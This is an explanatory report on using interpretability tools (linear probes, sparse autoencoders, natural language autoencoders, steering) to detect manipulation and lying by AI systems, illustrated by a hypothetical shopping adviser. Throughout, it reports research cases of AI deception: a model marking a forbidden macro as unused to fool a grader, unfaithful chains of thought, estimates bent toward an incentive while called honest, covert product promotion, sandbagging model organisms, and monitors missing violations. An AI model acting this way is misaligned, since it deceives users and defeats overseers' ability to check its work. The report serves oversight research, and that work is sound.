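# Using interpretability tools to expose an AI's manipulative reasoning to a human overseer

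## Manipulation, the overseer and what can be read inside a model

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model while it produces its output. In most oversight of AI, a person or another AI judges a model only by what it wrote and did. Manipulation is hard to detect this way because a manipulative message and an honest one can be word for word the same. Researchers therefore want to know whether they can use a model's internal activity to tell the two apart.

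Suppose a man who lives in a small flat asks an AI shopping adviser for a washing machine under €600. The adviser recommends machine A, which fits under a counter, runs quietly and gets good ratings from people in flats. It adds that machine B is also decent, though some owners mention vibration on the fast spin. All of this is true. The adviser may have compared the two machines and found A better for him, or its operator may earn a commission on A and it may have mentioned the vibration only to put him off B. Someone reading the transcript cannot tell which, because the adviser would write the same thing in either case.

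*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports something close to this among real shoppers. The researchers marked a random fifth of the titles in a large catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from it. On an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% of people picked one, about what chance would give. When a chatbot was told to promote those books, 61.2% picked one. When it was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% still did, and participants' accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell from 17.9% to 9.5%.

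Fabrication appeared only 3 percentage points more often in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. The best predictors of someone choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the rival books and flat descriptions that gave no reason to want them. This is a correlation, because the chatbots chose when to use these tactics. An honest bookseller could have written any one of these caveats or descriptions. Salvi and colleagues could tell that the pattern was not honest opinion because they had assigned the sponsorships at random and could compare hundreds of conversations, but an overseer who sees only one conversation can't make that comparison.

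An assistant can also steer users through the questions it asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tests this on synthetic shoppers. The assistant asks about an attribute on which the sponsored product excels, the shopper answers truthfully, and a recommender that follows those answers faithfully can still pick the wrong product. The test rightly includes cases where the sponsored product is the best one, because a recommendation that suits the sponsor is not in itself evidence of manipulation.

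In the bookshop experiment, somebody had written the instruction to persuade, so an investigator with access to the chatbot's instructions could have read it without using interpretability tools. Detection is harder when there is no written instruction to find. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models for the chance that the AI bubble will pop, while mentioning that the user might invest in a particular AI company. Although nothing in the prompt asked it to, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic, its own developer, than when it was OpenAI.

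### Persuasion, lying, deception and manipulation

Writers on the subject use these four words in overlapping ways. Jones and Bergen (2024) review the competing definitions in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* and settle on a set that is adequate for this report.

*Persuasion* is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that they could in principle resist. In its honest form, which Jones and Bergen call rational persuasion, the persuader gives the reasons openly. For example, the adviser shows the man that machine A uses less water than B, and he changes his mind after checking both figures.

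*Lying* means stating something one does not believe, intending the listener to believe it. The adviser lies when it looks up the stock, finds forty of machine B, and tells him that B is sold out. An adviser that said the same thing because its information was outdated would be wrong but not lying. Only the first adviser tells a knowing falsehood, which is a statement the model makes while believing it false.

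*Deception* means causing a false belief, and true statements can cause one. "No customer has returned machine A to us" may be true only because the shop started selling it last week, but the man concludes that the machine is reliable.

*Manipulation* is covert influence that bypasses or exploits someone's judgement, with or without false statements. Suppose the man has let slip that he decides badly when hurried. Whenever he starts to favour B again, the adviser reminds him that the discount on A ends tonight. The discount does end tonight, and he believes nothing false about either machine.

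Jones and Bergen treat deception as one kind of manipulation. They concede that there may be no clear line between manipulation and rational persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example. The washing-machine case involves this kind of selection.

A deeper dispute is whether a language model can believe or intend anything. Some philosophers hold that models have the right kind of causal connection to the world for beliefs or intentions, and others that they learn only patterns in the form of language. One response is to drop the mental vocabulary and call any output deceptive if it leaves people with false beliefs, but this puts an accidental error in the same class as a falsehood that appears only when the model stands to gain from it. Whatever one's philosophy, a charge of manipulation must include something that can be tested. Jones and Bergen reserve the term *strategic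 deception* for behaviour that depends on incentives or instructions, which an experimenter can vary.

### The user and the overseer

The man buying the washing machine is a user. The overseer is the person who must decide whether the AI manipulated someone. During training, the overseer grades the model's answers or leaves the grading to an AI judge. After release, the overseer might be an auditor investigating a complaint.

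A model can manipulate the overseer as well as the user. An outsider can examine the effects on a manipulated user, such as a bad purchase, but manipulating the overseer compromises the examination itself. The overseer relies on material that the target model (the AI under examination) has largely produced, and a model that has learned what graders look for can produce material that fits.

In one instance during the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model used a macro despite task instructions ruling macros out, and put a variable called `No_macro_used`, set to true, at the top of its script. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied a tool that turns a model's internal states into text. The resulting descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead a presumed grader.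 The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* quotes one of the phrases, "possibly to cheat detection". None of this reasoning appeared in the model's written output. A sharp reviewer might have distrusted the variable anyway, but could not have ruled out a careless leftover from the text alone.

Methods that use only the model's text and actions are *black-box* methods. Those that also use its internal activity are *white-box*.

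### From tokens to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each. In a large model the list runs to thousands of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. At each layer the model does two things for every token. It pulls in information from the lists of earlier tokens, a step known as attention, and it does some further computation on the result. It adds what it finds to the token's list and hands the list on. In symbols, if $h_t^{(l)}$ is the list for token $t$ at layer $l$, then

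$$h_t^{(l+1)} = h_t^{(l)} + \text{update}_l\big(h_1^{(l)}, \dots, h_t^{(l)}\big).$$

The list $h_t^{(l)}$ is an *activation*. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

That last step leaves out almost everything in the activations. A choice among 100,000 possible tokens carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the activations behind it hold thousands of numbers at every layer. Attention lets later tokens draw on earlier activations directly, so information from the start of a conversation can shape the answer at its end without ever appearing as a word.

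A rhyming task gives a harmless example of a model representing something it has not yet written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Their tool's descriptions of the activation at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, mentioned "rabbit". An adviser could similarly represent which machine the sponsor prefers, or the user's tendency to panic near a deadline, throughout a conversation that mentions neither.

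### Four ways of using activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. They collect activations from cases where they know whether the property is present, such as honest statements and lies, and fit a rule that separates the two groups. The probe then returns a score for each new activation.

*Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features* need no labelled examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) summarises a common hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and each neuron takes part in many of them. A sparse autoencoder looks for a large set of directions from which it can rebuild any given activation by adding just a few together. Many of these directions match a concept, but a person or another model has to work out which concept, usually from the passages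 where the direction is most active.

Other tools describe activations in words. An *activation oracle* is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), the tool in the macro and rhyme examples, is a pair of models. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The descriptions are easy to read, but their details are sometimes false.

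In *steering*, researchers add a chosen direction to a model's activations and see whether its behaviour changes. In the rhyme experiment, they built a direction that replaced the rabbit theme with a mouse theme, and the model's second line changed accordingly about half the time. This is evidence that the representation helped to produce the rhyme, which reading the activations alone could not have provided.

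### How to score a detector

Most detectors give a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be to count as a sign of manipulation. Suppose an overseer has ten conversations and knows that four contain manipulation. A detector scores them as follows.

| True status | Detector scores |
|---|---|
| Manipulative (4) | 0.92, 0.81, 0.64, 0.35 |
| Innocent (6) | 0.70, 0.48, 0.30, 0.22, 0.15, 0.06 |

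If the overseer flags everything above 0.6, the detector catches three of the four guilty conversations. Its *recall*, the share of guilty conversations flagged, is 75%. It also flags one of the six innocent conversations, a *false-positive rate* of about 17%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 avoids flagging any innocent conversations but catches only two guilty ones. Lowering it to 0.33 catches all four guilty conversations but also flags two innocent ones.

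*AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures the detector's performance without setting a threshold. It is the chance that a random guilty case scores above a random innocent one, which is 50% for a detector that guesses. The table contains 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs, and the guilty case scores higher in 21 of them, so the AUROC is 21/24, or 87.5%.

A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still be useless as an alarm. If this detector screened 10,000 conversations, ten of them manipulative, with the threshold at 0.6, it would catch seven or eight of the ten and flag about 1,665 innocent ones, so fewer than one flag in 200 would be correct. For anyone facing an accusation, recall at a very low false-positive rate matters more than AUROC.

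Calculating any of these figures also requires knowing which cases are manipulative, and outside experiments nobody knows this. Researchers often work around the problem by studying *model organisms*, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw, but such a flaw may not resemble one that arises by itself.

### Why not just read the reasoning?

Current models usually write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. It is in plain language and takes no extra work to read, and reading it does catch some problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from many of the leading labs and institutes, calls this monitoring imperfect but recommends investing in it. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Monitorability* that a weak monitor detects more when it can see the reasoning, and also makes better use of extra computing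 time.

However, the chain of thought is a product of the model's computation, not a record of it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the architecture. A model works along many pathways at once, but written reasoning is sequential, so it must omit most of what influenced the answer. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers found features inside the model that worked like a lookup table ("something near 36 plus something near 60") alongside features for ordinary addition. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying digits, as children learn to do in school, and didn't mention the lookup. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the general problem in terms of the routes information takes. In faithful reasoning, information goes from the prompt through the chain of thought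 to the answer, but it can also go directly from the prompt to the answer. *Unverbalized reasoning* is whatever a model represents internally but writes in neither the chain of thought nor the answer.

How often this defeats a monitor depends heavily on what the monitor is looking for. Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models the same nudge in two forms, either as a direct order to act on some detail and conceal it or as a passing remark, such as that an airline had been criticised for its labour practices. An AI monitor that knew exactly which nudge to look for then checked the cases where behaviour had shifted. On everyday either-or choices, it caught 62% of the shifts under the secret order and 16% under the passing remark. When the models received a developer-style instruction to concentrate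 on practical factors, detection of the remark's influence fell to 5%, although the remark still swayed choices almost as much.

The order to hide something was easier to catch than the casual influence, because the models tended to discuss the order in their reasoning. But when models chose software libraries for a coding task, the monitor caught 93% of shifts even from passing remarks. It also did better when the nudge took several steps to work out. On the either-or choices, detection rose from 12% to 51% for the nudges that the researchers could rewrite that way. A model that has to write out its reasoning gives the monitor evidence to check, but a model can prefer machine A to machine B without working anything out.

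A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe how it reached its answer. In another test, Betley and colleagues asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and added that an answer on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. In one run, where answers up to 40 million would trigger the donation, Claude Opus 4.6 calculated 54 million, then 52.6, 48 and 41 million, and finally answered 36 million. The summary of its reasoning repeatedly called the estimate honest. Across runs, roughly 90% of this model's answers fell on the side that triggered the donation, compared with the 50% expected from an indifferent model. A suspicious reader could have noticed the drift in the transcript of that one run, but a reader who took the stated reasons at face value would have been misinformed.

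Some of the evidence against trusting chains of thought is weaker than it looks. A popular test plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions using it. Barez and colleagues cite mention rates of about 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. They also note a criticism that such tests overstate the problem, since a hint can shape the written steps without being named.

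The newest results, however, are worrying. In a UK government test reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of violations by GPT-6 Astra and missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI has published neither the number of records nor an explanation, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result contradicts the finding that more reasoning helps the monitor. Plausible justifications in the reasoning may have persuaded the monitor to dismiss its suspicions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's tests of models before release, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

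Activations aren't more reliable evidence by default, since probes and verbal descriptions of activations have errors of their own. Anyone who wants to present this evidence to an overseer first has to state the suspected manipulation precisely enough that some observation could refute it. They can then use detectors to find candidate cases, including both knowing falsehoods and manipulation that contains no lie. For each flagged case, tools that put activations into words suggest what the model was representing at that point, and interventions such as steering test whether that content produced the behaviour or merely accompanied it. The evidence is ready to present only after these steps, and the overseer has to be able to check it.

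## What has to be shown before a judge can call it manipulation

To call an AI manipulative is to say several things about it at once, and no probe can test them all with a single score. Suppose a complainant says that the shopping adviser mentioned the vibration to steer the man away from machine B and towards machine A, on which its operator earns a commission. An overseer can split this into five claims, any of which could turn out to be false:

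1. The adviser believed something other than what it conveyed.
2. It represented the man's state of mind, or a weakness of his.
3. It aimed at a change in what he believed or did.
4. It hid the means.
5. These representations drove what it wrote.

On belief, the adviser conveyed that A was the better machine for this man's flat. The charge of manipulation is stronger if, while the adviser was writing, its activations represented B as the better fit, or the vibration complaints as too rare to matter. If they represented A as the better fit, the adviser meant what it said, regardless of the commission. The charge can hold even if every sentence was true, because the judge compares what the activations represented with the overall impression the adviser gave. In the case of the reminders about tonight's discount, the man wrongly thinks they are meant to help him.

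Showing that the adviser represented the man's worries is, on its own, weak evidence of manipulation, since a considerate adviser would also keep in mind that he dislikes noise. The evidence is stronger when the trait, such as a tendency to panic near a deadline, has no bearing on which machine suits him. The case for manipulation is weaker if the adviser gives every customer the same caveat. A tool finding no representation of his weakness is less strong evidence against manipulation, because the tool may have missed it.

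Every recommendation aims to change someone's mind, so the overseer needs to know what change the adviser was trying to make. Suppose an AI adviser warns a man choosing between products A and B that B will vibrate on his floor. If a representation of him buying A was active before the adviser wrote the warning, that would suggest it chose the warning to get the sale. The overseer can also rerun the conversation with the man saying he has moved to a house with a concrete floor. An adviser trying to inform him will drop the warning, while one trying to sell him A will look for another fault in B.

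The incriminating finding would be that the adviser represented both the commission and keeping it from the customer. An adviser that never represented the commission could leave it out without hiding it, and one that mentioned it openly didn't hide it either.

Finally, a model can represent a commission without that affecting its answer. If suppressing the representation makes the vibration remark disappear, the representation helped to produce the remark. If the answer stays the same, this part of the charge is weaker, though the same information may be stored elsewhere in the model.

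A judge can call it manipulation only if all five conditions are met, because honest advice can meet some of them. For example, a salesman who is open about his aims knows his customer's worries and wants the sale, but the customer is aware of this.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that learn to manipulate although nobody designed them to, and describes manipulation along four axes.

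A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. To find incentives, Carroll and colleagues recommend causal influence diagrams, which are graphs linking a system's decisions to the things they affect and to its reward. The system has an incentive to influence a person's beliefs if a path runs from its decision to its reward through those beliefs. For an adviser whose developer rewarded it for sales of A, one such path is

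$$\text{caveat about B} \rightarrow \text{the man's opinion of B} \rightarrow \text{purchase of A} \rightarrow \text{reward}.$$

The path shows that influence would benefit the adviser, but the adviser may never have learned to exploit it. An auditor would look for evidence of that learning mainly in the records of how the developer trained the adviser. Activations help a little by showing which concepts the adviser uses, and therefore what belongs in the graph.

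A system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues review several ways to make the idea testable. Under one, based on criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. The adviser could have left out the remark about the vibration, and an investigator can find out whether it learns of sales and gains from them. Activations could contribute most to establishing whether it foresaw the remark's effect, because that depends on its internal model of the customer.

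*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On this account, someone who knows about the influence and accepts it is being persuaded, and someone who knows but does not accept it is being coerced. Activations can provide evidence of whether the adviser represented something as a secret, but not of what the man knew. It is also unclear what he would have to know for the influence not to be covert. People may not know how a system decides, how its developer trained it, or even that it is operating, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer fits every context. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies their account to the Act's ban on techniques that are "purposefully" manipulative. It accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it can backfire.

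*Harm* depends on facts outside the model. In one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms someone if they would have been better off overall without it. To apply this to the man, a judge would have to know how B would have performed in his kitchen and choose a comparison, since without the adviser he might have used a search engine or asked a neighbour. Activations could at most show that the adviser expected him to be worse off.

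The five claims do not include harm because manipulation need not cause any. The man may be delighted with machine A. Experimenters can more easily measure a shift in belief. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user, and uses belief shift to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation protects people. Such a shift is evidence of influence, but honest advice shifts beliefs too.

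### Why known cases are hard to build

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks the known cases it needs to score a detector. They focus on strategic deception, which they define as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons why an apparent example of strategic deception may not be one.

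The behaviour may be a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player's bluff, by contrast, depends on what the player thinks the opponent will infer. One test for the dog is whether it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it does, it is probably acting from habit.

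Smith and colleagues apply this to a model that other researchers had trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. These descriptions closely resemble the bookshop chatbot's flat descriptions of rival books. The loan model may have planned to conceal its bias, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but nobody knows whether it was, or therefore whether a deception detector should have flagged the model.

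The model may also be playing a role. A prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty test, casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents under the White House after a security incident. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that it was, and included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label this reply dishonest, but it reads like fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the same model who would most likely write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers. The question itself may have raised that suspicion, so this doesn't prove that the model recognized the scenario as artificial while answering.

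Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen", Gemini dropped the claim once it was invited to stop roleplaying. The first prompt seems to have changed the model's belief about itself, so its answers were probably sincere. Likewise, if the operator's prompt describes A as the best machine for flats, the shopping adviser may believe it.

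Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran into these problems in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They collected about 200,000 examples by asking models a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and looking for contradictions. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies with full information about each case, about 25% of the labels changed. 46% of the labels were unstable in tests of whether a model judges a statement differently when it appears to be the model's own. Some of the supposed lies were probably random variation between answers.

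One remedy is to label a case deceptive only when the model admits the deception in its chain of thought. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models but incomplete, because it treats the model as honest whenever it does not admit deceiving. A detector could then score perfectly by recognising talk of deception. Another remedy is to study naturally arising behaviour, but this leaves more competing explanations to rule out. Detectors developed on simple cases may also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue only that nobody could currently demonstrate this.

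### Three kinds of evidence for belief

A more modest approach is to test only whether the model said something it knew was false. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) does this, explicitly setting aside deceptive intent and statements that are misleading but true. It accepts any of three kinds of evidence for what the model believes.

The simplest evidence of what the adviser believed is in its context. If the stock system reports forty units of machine B and the adviser says that B is sold out, anyone with the transcript can label the statement as one the adviser believed was false. That label would still be correct if the stock system was wrong and B really had sold out, because it depends on what the adviser believed.

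Neutral elicitation covers cases that the transcript cannot settle. Let $C$ be a context containing some pressure or incentive, and $\tilde{C}$ the same context with the smallest change that removes it. The researchers credit the model with believing $s$ if

$$\text{in } \tilde{C} \text{ it asserts } s \text{ with high probability, and in } C \text{ it asserts } \neg s,$$

provided that its training gives reason to expect the pressure to have this effect and that $\tilde{C}$ contains no competing incentive. An adviser that calls B quiet enough for a flat, but calls it too loud once the prompt mentions a commission on A, would meet this test. Hollinsworth and colleagues used it on multiple-choice exam questions. They kept a question only if the model chose the same answer in ten out of ten neutral attempts, then planted a hint that pointed to a different answer. Ten consistent answers make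 random variation an unlikely explanation. They don't exclude the possibility that the hint changed the model's mind, which is the problem Smith and colleagues found with Gemini and Qwen.

The third kind of evidence comes from training. Researchers can credit a model with a belief if it performs well on training data that it could not have predicted without internalising that belief. This covers common knowledge from the original training and beliefs that researchers add later. Hollinsworth and colleagues built a model organism much like the shopping adviser. When the system prompt marks a customer as an enterprise user, the model steers questions about renting computer chips towards Bird Labs, a fictional provider, and denies doing so. For customers on the free tier, it behaves like the original model.

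When asked about this goal, the model gives enterprise and free users the same denial. The researchers' probe flagged most of the denials to enterprise users but almost none of those to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may in effect believe it has no such goal when it is serving a free user. An auditor posing as a free user could therefore get a sincere denial from a model that manipulates enterprise users.

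### Do model organisms believe what they are said to believe?

A model's training is evidence that it holds a belief only if it needed that belief to reproduce the training data, and models can often reproduce the data without it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of publicly available model organisms and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

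For three of the model families, the original researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these teams wrote that its models, trained to underperform on tests, probably didn't think of themselves as doing so. For other families, the researchers had kept the secret out of the training data, which makes memorisation less likely but does not rule out a learned association. The best-supported family was trained to assume that the user is of a particular gender and to deny knowing it. But on new tasks, one of these models, which was supposed to believe the user was female, assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

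Many of these organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose reports about itself are unreliable. Before any special training, it wrongly answered yes to four of 22 questions about its goals, including whether it had a hidden objective. It also confessed to four behaviours nobody had trained into it, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A confession from this model is therefore poor evidence that it knows of a secret, and a denial may be no better as evidence that it doesn't.

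Errors also affected a dataset in which models supposedly lie to avoid helping someone build a weapon. The dataset counts a wrong answer as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is harmless. An automated check disputed the official correct answer in 34% of the examples labelled as lies, compared with 13% of those labelled honest, so some of the supposed lies may have been correct answers.

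Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 organisms of their own from two Qwen models that reason before answering. They wrote a system prompt describing a hidden behaviour, collected the model's responses under that prompt, had another model edit them for consistency, and trained the original model on the results with the prompt removed. The finished organisms discuss the secret in their chain of thought and deny it in their answers. The researchers discarded any response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

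Since the training data included the reasoning, a model might only be reciting it. The researchers therefore tested two kinds of organism on unfamiliar tasks where the belief matters but nobody asks about it. One task was to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. An organism trained to believe the user is female wrote *je suis allée*, the feminine form. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of such cases when built on the older Qwen model and 78% when built on the newer one. Organisms trained to do badly at mathematics reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems. Even a model with a firm belief would not reach 100%, because it could complete some tasks acceptably without using the belief.

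This is the most careful verification so far, but Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in it. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so researchers can verify, and include in the test set, only lies that some method already exposes. The belief appears in their model organisms' chain of thought, which partly explains why a monitor that reads the chain of thought scored best on them.

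Even a verified belief may not be active at the moment that matters. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on these organisms, the one trained to fail at mathematics was the only one they couldn't classify well. Their probe recognised its denials once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. They conclude that the model doesn't necessarily believe it has this goal when someone asks about it without such an example. That is compatible with the 94% result, which came from giving it mathematics problems. But a weak probe would also produce a poor score, and a probe's designers have an incentive to blame the label instead. They did cross-check with activation oracles, but those are also fallible.

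### Why intent is harder to establish than belief

An overseer can check a belief against a stock record, a neutral answer or the ending of a French verb, but has nothing similar to check an aim against. The adviser may have mentioned vibration because it wanted the commission, was following the operator's wishes, was trying to seem thorough, or was imitating the many product reviews that end with a caveat.

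Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty with a triangle of beliefs, desires and actions, in which knowing two usually lets an observer infer the third. If a dog wants food but takes it only when nobody seems to be watching, an observer can infer something about what it believes. This works because biologists know roughly what animals want. Nobody knows what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so an observer has to infer both its beliefs and its desires from its behaviour, and many combinations fit.

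People reveal their intentions when their actions contradict their words, but an adviser that only chats takes no separate action. Smith and colleagues are therefore more hopeful about agents that use tools. If an adviser says B is sold out and then reserves one for another customer, it has shown that it knew B was available. Showing why it lied takes more evidence. If removing the commission changes the answer, then the answer depends on the commission, but a reflex could produce the same dependence. To show planning, an experimenter also has to vary what the customer believes and see whether the adviser adapts.

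Reading activations does not automatically solve this. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, point out that nobody has worked out how descriptions such as "deceptive" relate to a model's mechanisms. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside so that another can attack. The program may contain no representation of a discovered attack, because each one results from its search through possible moves. An adviser's tendency to push A could likewise have no single representation for a probe to find. If a probe did find the concept of a sale, that would not show manipulation, because an honest adviser in a shop would have the concept too.

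Current tests reflect this imbalance. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, noted in a retrospective on a lie-detection contest that the lies often rested on factual claims a judge could check without understanding the model's goals. The remark about vibration contains no such claim. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a lie detector scores only assertions, and that a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false.

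## Detecting statements the model believes to be false

Suppose the shopping adviser tells the man that machine B is sold out. A lie detector takes the activations the adviser computed while writing that sentence and estimates the probability that the adviser believed B was in stock. Most such detectors are probes, and the simplest kind of probe is the linear probe.

### How a linear probe works

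A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If $h$ is the activation, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant, then

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where $p$ is the estimated probability that the statement is a lie. The function $\sigma$, called the sigmoid, squeezes any total into the range from 0 to 1.

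Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. With $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$, the activation $(1.2, 0.4)$ gives a total of $2 \times 1.2 - 1 \times 0.4 - 0.5 = 1.5$ and a probability of $\sigma(1.5)$, or about 0.82. The activation $(0.3, 0.9)$ gives a total of $-0.8$ and a probability of about 0.31.

To find the weights, researchers collect activations from statements they have labelled as lies or as honest. They then adjust $w$ and $b$ to make a penalty as small as possible, leaving the target model unchanged. The usual penalty is $-\ln p$ for a lie and $-\ln(1-p)$ for an honest statement. If the first activation above came from a lie and the second from an honest statement, the penalties are 0.20 and 0.37. A probe that gave every statement a score of 50% would get a penalty of 0.69 on each. If the first activation had come from an honest statement,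 its penalty would be 1.70, and training would shift the weights to lower that activation's score.

A probe can learn any difference between the two groups of examples it is trained on. For instance, if every lie in the training data follows an instruction to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction.

Researchers also have to choose which layer of the model to use. They often use one about two-thirds of the way through, but *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found that the best layer depends on the kind of lie. The paper compared a layer a fifth of the way through a Mistral model with one two-thirds of the way through. In a game where the model has to convince the user of something false about itself, the deeper layer raised AUROC from 76% to 84%. When the model gave wrong answers to questions about hazardous knowledge, the deeper layer lowered AUROC from 64%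 to 31%, although Cooney and colleagues have found many of the labels in the hazardous-knowledge dataset doubtful.

A probe's score also depends on which tokens it reads. Some probes read only the last token of an answer. Others average over all of them, so one false sentence in a long, otherwise honest answer has little effect on the score.

Finally, someone has to set the threshold, usually by scoring honest responses and picking a value that only about 1% of them exceed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a test of AI agents that use tools such as email, shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its probe for false reports had an AUROC of 97.9%, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent turns, it caught only seven of the 37 runs that contained a false report. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% it caught all 37. The activations came from a GLM model reading transcripts that Gemini had written,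 so the test shows that one model's activations can reveal another model's false report, but it does not show what Gemini believed.

### From false statements to intended deception

Moustafa and colleagues trace the first probes of this kind to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 trained classifiers on a model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Burns and colleagues had already looked for a similar signal without using labels, and Marks and Tegmark found that a linear probe can separate true and false statements about simple facts, such as the locations of cities. These studies mostly gave the model statements to read, so they tested whether it could tell that a sentence was false, not whether a probe could catch it lying.

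The early probes were also fragile. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) notes that Azaria and Mitchell's probes misclassified negated versions of the statements they were trained on. For example, a probe trained on "the sky is green" can misclassify "the sky is not blue".

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues tried to detect the intention to deceive. As Natarajan and colleagues describe the design, the researchers inserted a simple statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The replies were identical, and the probe had to use the activations to classify which instruction had come before. The researchers left out the last five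 tokens of each reply, so the probe's input might cover "The blue whale is the" but not the words that made the statement true or false.

The probe trained on this small contrast worked surprisingly well on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a test. Jayabahu (2026) reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the probe's AUROC in such settings is 96% to 99.9%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what looks like an error in the released code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, but the method scores a whole response by the average of its token scores. With the threshold corrected, recall on a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

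### What the probes had learned

A probe trained on contrasting instructions may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) told Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely, and trained probes that separated the two groups with an AUROC of at least 99.8%. However, in 29% to 41% of the cases where the model was told to lie, it gave the correct answer. The probes picked out these cases just as well as the real lies, so they were responding to the order, or perhaps to an intention that the model never carried out. An overseer investigating a complaint would need to know which, because they could find an instruction by reading the prompt, and a model that was told to lie may still have told the truth.

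Kumar also asked the models to answer in styles such as pirate slang or formal academic prose. On the largest model, average AUROC fell to 48.5%, no better than guessing. In a second experiment, a probe trained on four of the styles scored 98.3% on the other four. Kumar reports that more varied training solves the problem, but most of the recovery seems to come from reading a different layer, where a probe trained without any added styles already scored 92.1%.

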